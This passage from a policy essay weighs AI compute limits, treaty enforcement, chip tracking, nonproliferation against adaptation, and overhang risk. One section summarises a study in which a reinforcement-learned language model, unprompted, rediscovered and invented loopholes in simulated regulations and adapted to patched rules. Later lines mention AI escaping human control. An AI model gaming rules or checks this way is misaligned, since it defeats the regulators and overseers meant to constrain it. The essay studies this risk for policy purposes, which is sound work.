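Most of the political obstacles are in the easier categories, because governments can change their minds about matters such as inspections. Once a more efficient training method is known, researchers can't undo that knowledge.

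Barnett thinks the difficulty of enforcing limits rises especially sharply once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If a government ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, the government could not prove to a rival that no copy had survived. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere in case someone was running a copy.

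This exposes a weakness in the 2025 draft, which controls training but lets people run existing models. The assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave unrestricted is harder to defend now than in 2025, given GPT-6 Astra's results on AISI's hardened cyber range. A model can be good at cyberattacks without being catastrophic in Barnett's sense, but a treaty written today might have to restrict some existing models.

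Barnett finds no clear point of no return, because nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many or measure exactly which model is too dangerous. He concludes that governments should prepare early by recording where chips are, building location checks into new ones, and keeping chip production concentrated. These measures are much less burdensome than a halt. His argument supports early preparation better than it supports the halt itself, since someone could give the same warning at any time without saying what evidence would prove it wrong. He also defines restraint as the kind of regime MIRI's draft describes. Even if that regime became impossible, governments content with less certainty could still use other tools, such as liability and safety reporting.

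Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centres, where inspectors can find the hardware. This is in tension with current American policy. The United States has just restricted renting by Chinese companies, which gives them more reason to acquire chips that nobody outside China can monitor.

### Loopholes that a model can find

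Lawyers and engineers found most of the loopholes in earlier limits, but AI models may now make them easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Wei Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated environments with rules based on past regulations and trained a language model in them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of those already known in the original rules. It also found new ones, and when the researchers patched a rule, it adjusted its strategy to comply with the new wording.

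The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. But the result may overstate how much the model worked out for itself, because people had already written about many of these loopholes and it may have read about them in training. A simulation also can't reproduce a suspicious judge, a regulator who changes the rules halfway through, or the cost of carrying out a plan. The experiment did not test compute limits, and finding a gap in a definition of "training run" helps little if someone still has to obtain 10,000 chips.

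*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* is therefore better evidence about the cost of finding loopholes than about how much avoidance would follow. If that cost falls, small firms could afford the legal searches that only large ones pay for now. Regulators could run the same search on a draft rule before adopting it, but they then publish the rule and wait, while companies can keep searching in private.

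One response is to write tighter rules and revise them quickly. BIS took a year to close the gap that Nvidia used for the A800, and another eighteen months to restrict the H20. The draft treaty would let the technical body's director change a compute threshold immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require approval from both the United States and China. This would be fast enough to keep up with most inventions, but it would give one official great power over a large industry.

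Lawmakers could also adopt a broad standard that forbids any arrangement designed to get round the limit on dangerous models. Many countries' tax laws have a similar standard, which lets courts disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if it satisfies every specific rule. A developer could not get round such a standard by rewording a plan, but honest companies would have trouble knowing what was legal, and courts would take months to decide each case.

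The draft treaty sets exact thresholds, but it also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" and bans large training runs from using any method that isn't on an approved list. The list is the strongest defence against redesigning training to get around the thresholds, because a new method is illegal until somebody approves it. However, it blocks harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones.

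The better reply depends on who enforces the limit. Within one country, a court can interpret a broad standard, and a company that disagrees can appeal. The United States and China have no court that both would trust to decide whether a research programme advances towards superintelligence. Under the draft, either could use force based on its own reading. A crude number that both sides can measure is safer for a treaty, even though they would have to keep lowering it.

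## Whether to limit capability or prepare for its spread

Improving technology weakened several of the limits described so far, and better training methods could do the same to a cap on training compute. A government therefore has to decide how to divide its effort between maintaining a limit and preparing for it to fail. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Adaptation means reducing the harm the capability can do once many people have it.

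### The case for keeping dangerous AI in few hands

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, make an unusually clear case for nonproliferation. The reasoning behind such a policy is that AI that is good enough at programming and science will make it much easier to sabotage a power grid or release a new pathogen. Some groups would try, nobody can yet reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands of people or even millions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of this reasoning but not its conclusion.

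Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would therefore keep such AI away from these groups indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard the parameters of dangerous models, and build safeguards into the models that people can use. They treat rivalry between governments as a separate problem and would handle it through deterrence.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with access matters so much:

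successful attacks per year = N × a × s

The expected number of successful attacks a year is N × a × s, where N is the number of people or organisations with the capability, a is the chance that one of them attempts an attack in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a is one in 100,000 and s is 10 per cent. If 100 organisations have the capability, we should expect one successful attack every 10,000 years. If ten million people have it, we should expect ten a year. Defenders could then match the safety of the first case only by cutting s to one in a million, which would be hard to achieve against any kind of attack.

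A limit also stops people from doing useful things. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposes estimating it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is how strongly the restriction affects misuse divided by how strongly it affects legitimate use. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

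For example, suppose a model gets one harmful request for every 10,000 ordinary ones. The harmful request does $50,000 of damage on average, and an ordinary one is worth $10. The value ratio is 50,000 ÷ (10,000 × 10), or 0.5. A total ban stops both kinds equally, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.5. This means the ban costs twice as much as it saves. A filter that stops 90 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of ordinary ones has a targetedness of 30 and a product of 15. If the average damage were $200,000, even the ban would save more than it cost.

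Substitution weakens both measures. If four-fifths of the blocked attackers turn to an open-weight model and the blocked ordinary users go without, the filter's product falls from 15 to 3 and the ban's falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse later, when the police or an online platform can see what somebody is doing. They think restrictions on capability are warranted when later measures would not be effective enough, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction is available.

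### The case for preparing

Toner objects to indefinite nonproliferation mainly because matching any particular level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper, even as building the best model in the world gets more expensive. Chip controls can reduce the number of companies able to build a leading model, because each new leading model needs more chips than the last. But a rule meant to stop a novice from getting help with smallpox targets a fixed level of ability, so it has to cover cheaper and cheaper computers. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

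Toner would use the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do but most of them can't do it yet. The buffer starts with a clear forecast of the capability and ends when the capability is widely available, so better forecasting can lengthen it as much as a later release can. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggests using such periods to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help utilities prepare for AI-driven attacks. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these only as examples.

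*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find such measures. It traces a chain from a capability's development to its spread, its use, the first harm and then the wider damage. Capability limits act on development or spread, while adaptation acts on the later stages.

| Type of adaptation | Purpose | Example for a cyberattack on a power grid |
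|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make an attack harder or costlier to attempt | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stop an attempt from causing the first harm | AI tools that find and repair software flaws |
| Remedy | Reduce the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits, not replace them. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work. This process can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

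Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more hostile to limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation leaves society brittle, because a society that relies on restricting models has little else to protect it if somebody leaks one or an adversary learns to train one. They argue that restrictions also leave many applications dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions also concentrate expertise in a few companies, so that only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

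Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper that offers a precedent from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because a program's owners can examine it more deeply than an attacker can. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites.

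The brittleness argument is strongest against a government that imposes a limit and does nothing else. A hospital can still repair its software under a limit. If the limit fails after two years, the hospital will be worse off than without it only if the limit led people to prepare less or depend more on a few models. That could well happen, since governments rarely spend much on a danger they think they have under control, but a government could correct this political weakness.

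The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects some of the essay's premises in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among them are the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that its progress has strict speed limits. Faster progress would give defenders less time to prepare for each new danger, but it would also reduce how long any limit lasts, so it doesn't clearly favour one policy over the other.

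### When defence is weak

People can't repair the human body's vulnerability to a poison or a new virus the way programmers can repair software, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for restricting AI capabilities in these areas. Anderljung and Hazell agree that weak defence strengthens the case for restriction, and draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which countries restrict because they are so hard to defend against.

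One of their examples also shows how limits can fail. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could propose poisons instead of medicines. In a few hours it listed more than 40,000 molecules, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the program from public data and software and ran it on a 2015 laptop, so no plausible limit on chips would have stopped them.

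Anderljung and Hazell would keep such programs on monitored servers that withhold the most toxic results and record who asked for what. Scientists with a good reason could apply for an exemption. Some people could still build their own version, but fewer would be able to. They think that controls outside AI, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen their customers, probably matter even more.

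Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same kind of control. They point out that information about biological weapons is already online, and that restricting dangerous materials works no matter where an attacker got the advice. This is a good argument for restricting materials, but they also count practical laboratory skill among the barriers to an attack, and a capable AI tutor could lower that barrier. Toner would add vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and a limited delay in releasing the model, though she accepts that the delay may be too short.

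When defence is weak, even critics of nonproliferation want limits, though more on laboratory supplies than on models. Anderljung and Hazell count limits on supplies as a restriction on capability, while under Bernardi and colleagues' definition they are a form of avoidance, and therefore of adaptation.

Some of the dispute is about which danger to plan for. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation might be necessary if one expects superintelligence, but they are more worried about what people will do with AI.

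### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. Everyone would have it at once without a limit, which would delay its spread by six months. Defenders start repairs as soon as the model appears. If the repairs take four months, they finish two months before the model spreads. If the repairs take two years, the power stations are exposed for 18 months instead of 24.

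How much the delay reduces the danger depends on how often attackers succeed while the systems are exposed. If the chance of a disastrous attack is h in each month of exposure, the chance of at least one in m months is 1 − (1 − h)^m.

| Repair time | Monthly chance of disaster while exposed | Total chance without the limit | Total chance with a six-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% | 34.4% | 0% |
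| 24 months | 10% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 months | 1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 24 months | 1% | 21.4% | 16.5% |

When attacks are likely, the delay reduces risk by 34 percentage points if repair is quick but by only 7 if it is slow, because a disaster will probably still happen in the remaining 18 months. When attacks are rare, the delay reduces risk by 4 or 5 points whether repair is quick or slow. A short delay can be worthwhile even when defenders can't finish in time, provided that disasters are unlikely in any one month.

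The example assumes that repairs work completely and that defenders begin immediately. If defenders wait three months before starting a four-month programme, they leave the systems exposed for a month. They may also need the restricted model to find the flaws. The US order of June 2026 cut off everyone, including defenders, for its first two weeks. A limit like that delays repairs as well as attacks.

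### The overhang objection

Lifting a limit might also make AI development more dangerous than if there had been no limit, because of the overhang of chips and methods built up in the meantime. In the argument as Astral Codex Ten presents it, AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause slows research slightly, since researchers have fewer large models to test their ideas on, but chipmakers continue as before. When the pause ends, developers rush to train models on the new chips, and AI makes progress in one jump that it would otherwise have made gradually. Gradual progress is safer because developers can find and correct problems in weaker systems first.

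The jump at most returns AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. The objection is therefore about the speed of the jump and doesn't show that a pause makes AI more capable in the end.

The size of the jump depends on what the limit covers. Suppose chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, and methods become three times as efficient each year. The table shows by what factor a developer's effective compute could suddenly grow after five years on a fixed budget.

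| Hypothetical five-year limit | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new models; chips and research progress as before | 4 | 243 | 972 |
| Same ban, but methods improve only 1.5-fold a year | 4 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Same ban with slower research, and chips stop improving | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Cap on training compute; permitted models use new methods | 4 | 1 | 4 |

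A cap on compute produces a much smaller jump than a ban because developers can use new methods in permitted models as soon as those methods appear. The length of the limit matters even more. If the limit lasted six months instead of five years, the worst case in the table would be a doubling. Developers might also save up money and chips during a pause, which would make the jump larger. But they would need time to build data centres and prepare large training runs, so the jump would not be immediate.

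The objection assumes that chipmakers keep improving their products for customers who can't fully use them. It also assumes that researchers keep working in the field, that the limit holds until it ends, and that the government then removes it all at once. If some developers evade the limit, they will have used part of the accumulated progress before it ends, perhaps in secret.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents for overhang. A true precedent would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The paper found no good example. Most of the graphs came from a database of costs and production with 135 entries, and others came from 21 case studies of sudden advances.

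Of the cases AI Impacts examined, the land speed record came closest to showing rapid catch-up after an outside interruption. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend. Optical cables show a clearer pause and recovery, but their pause came from the difficulty of the technology itself. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper, though AI Impacts could not find data on production costs.

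AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, in 1975 scientists replaced a 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and discourages students from entering the field. Chipmakers have less reason to develop AI chips if their customers can't use them.

This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because few of them contain a pause with an outside cause. In the closest case, progress did speed up afterwards, because the aircraft industry had kept improving the engines. AI could resemble that case if a law capped training but let companies run existing models, since those companies would still want better chips. AI Impacts itself considers an overhang plausible, but thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate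 after a ban.

A government could reduce the jump by raising a limit in steps, as the United States did with its threshold for computer exports in the 1990s. Belrose doubted that this would work for AI, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and voters would want it lifted quickly. MIRI's draft treaty would instead reduce the jump by restricting research and chip development, but this would make the limit much more intrusive.

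### What the disagreement depends on

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. The measured lags of open-weight models support this for the present, when developers in most countries can legally publish a strong model, but they don't show how long a stricter limit would last. Many people also can't run the largest models they can download, so a company with a rack of chips might wait six months for a capability, while someone with only a laptop might wait the couple of years that Toner mentions.

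The two sides also worry about different evaders. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but those without a large cluster of chips can get a leading model only if a company or government publishes one or someone steals one. A capable developer in a country without the rule is therefore the most likely to defeat a limit on misuse, and it needn't break any law to do so. The underground laboratories Belrose describes would add to the danger from criminals only if the laboratories' models got out.

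Whether defence can catch up probably depends on the kind of attack. A browser company can send a repair to millions of users within days, while a water utility may run the same equipment for decades. Earlier flaw-finding tools have a good record, which is encouraging, but OpenAI's newest models have already beaten AISI's hardened but unmonitored test network. Defenders can use such models too. Measuring how long hospitals and utilities take to install an available repair would help show how much delay they need.

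Limiting capability and preparing for its spread are more compatible than they appear in the debate. In the earlier arithmetic, a limit that halves N and a defence that halves s together cut successful attacks by three-quarters. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a while, and thinks chip controls are a realistic way to limit the number of companies that can train leading models. She says many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also recommend early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops.

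Governments may adopt the limit without the preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has invested little in resilience. Resilience requires money from Congress and work by many agencies, hospitals and local authorities, while the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own. A limit would be easier to justify if the government published a repair programme with it and reported on the programme's progress.

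The hardest conflict to resolve is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage these models because they spread power and give defenders good tools, but admit that doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but changing course would not undo earlier releases.
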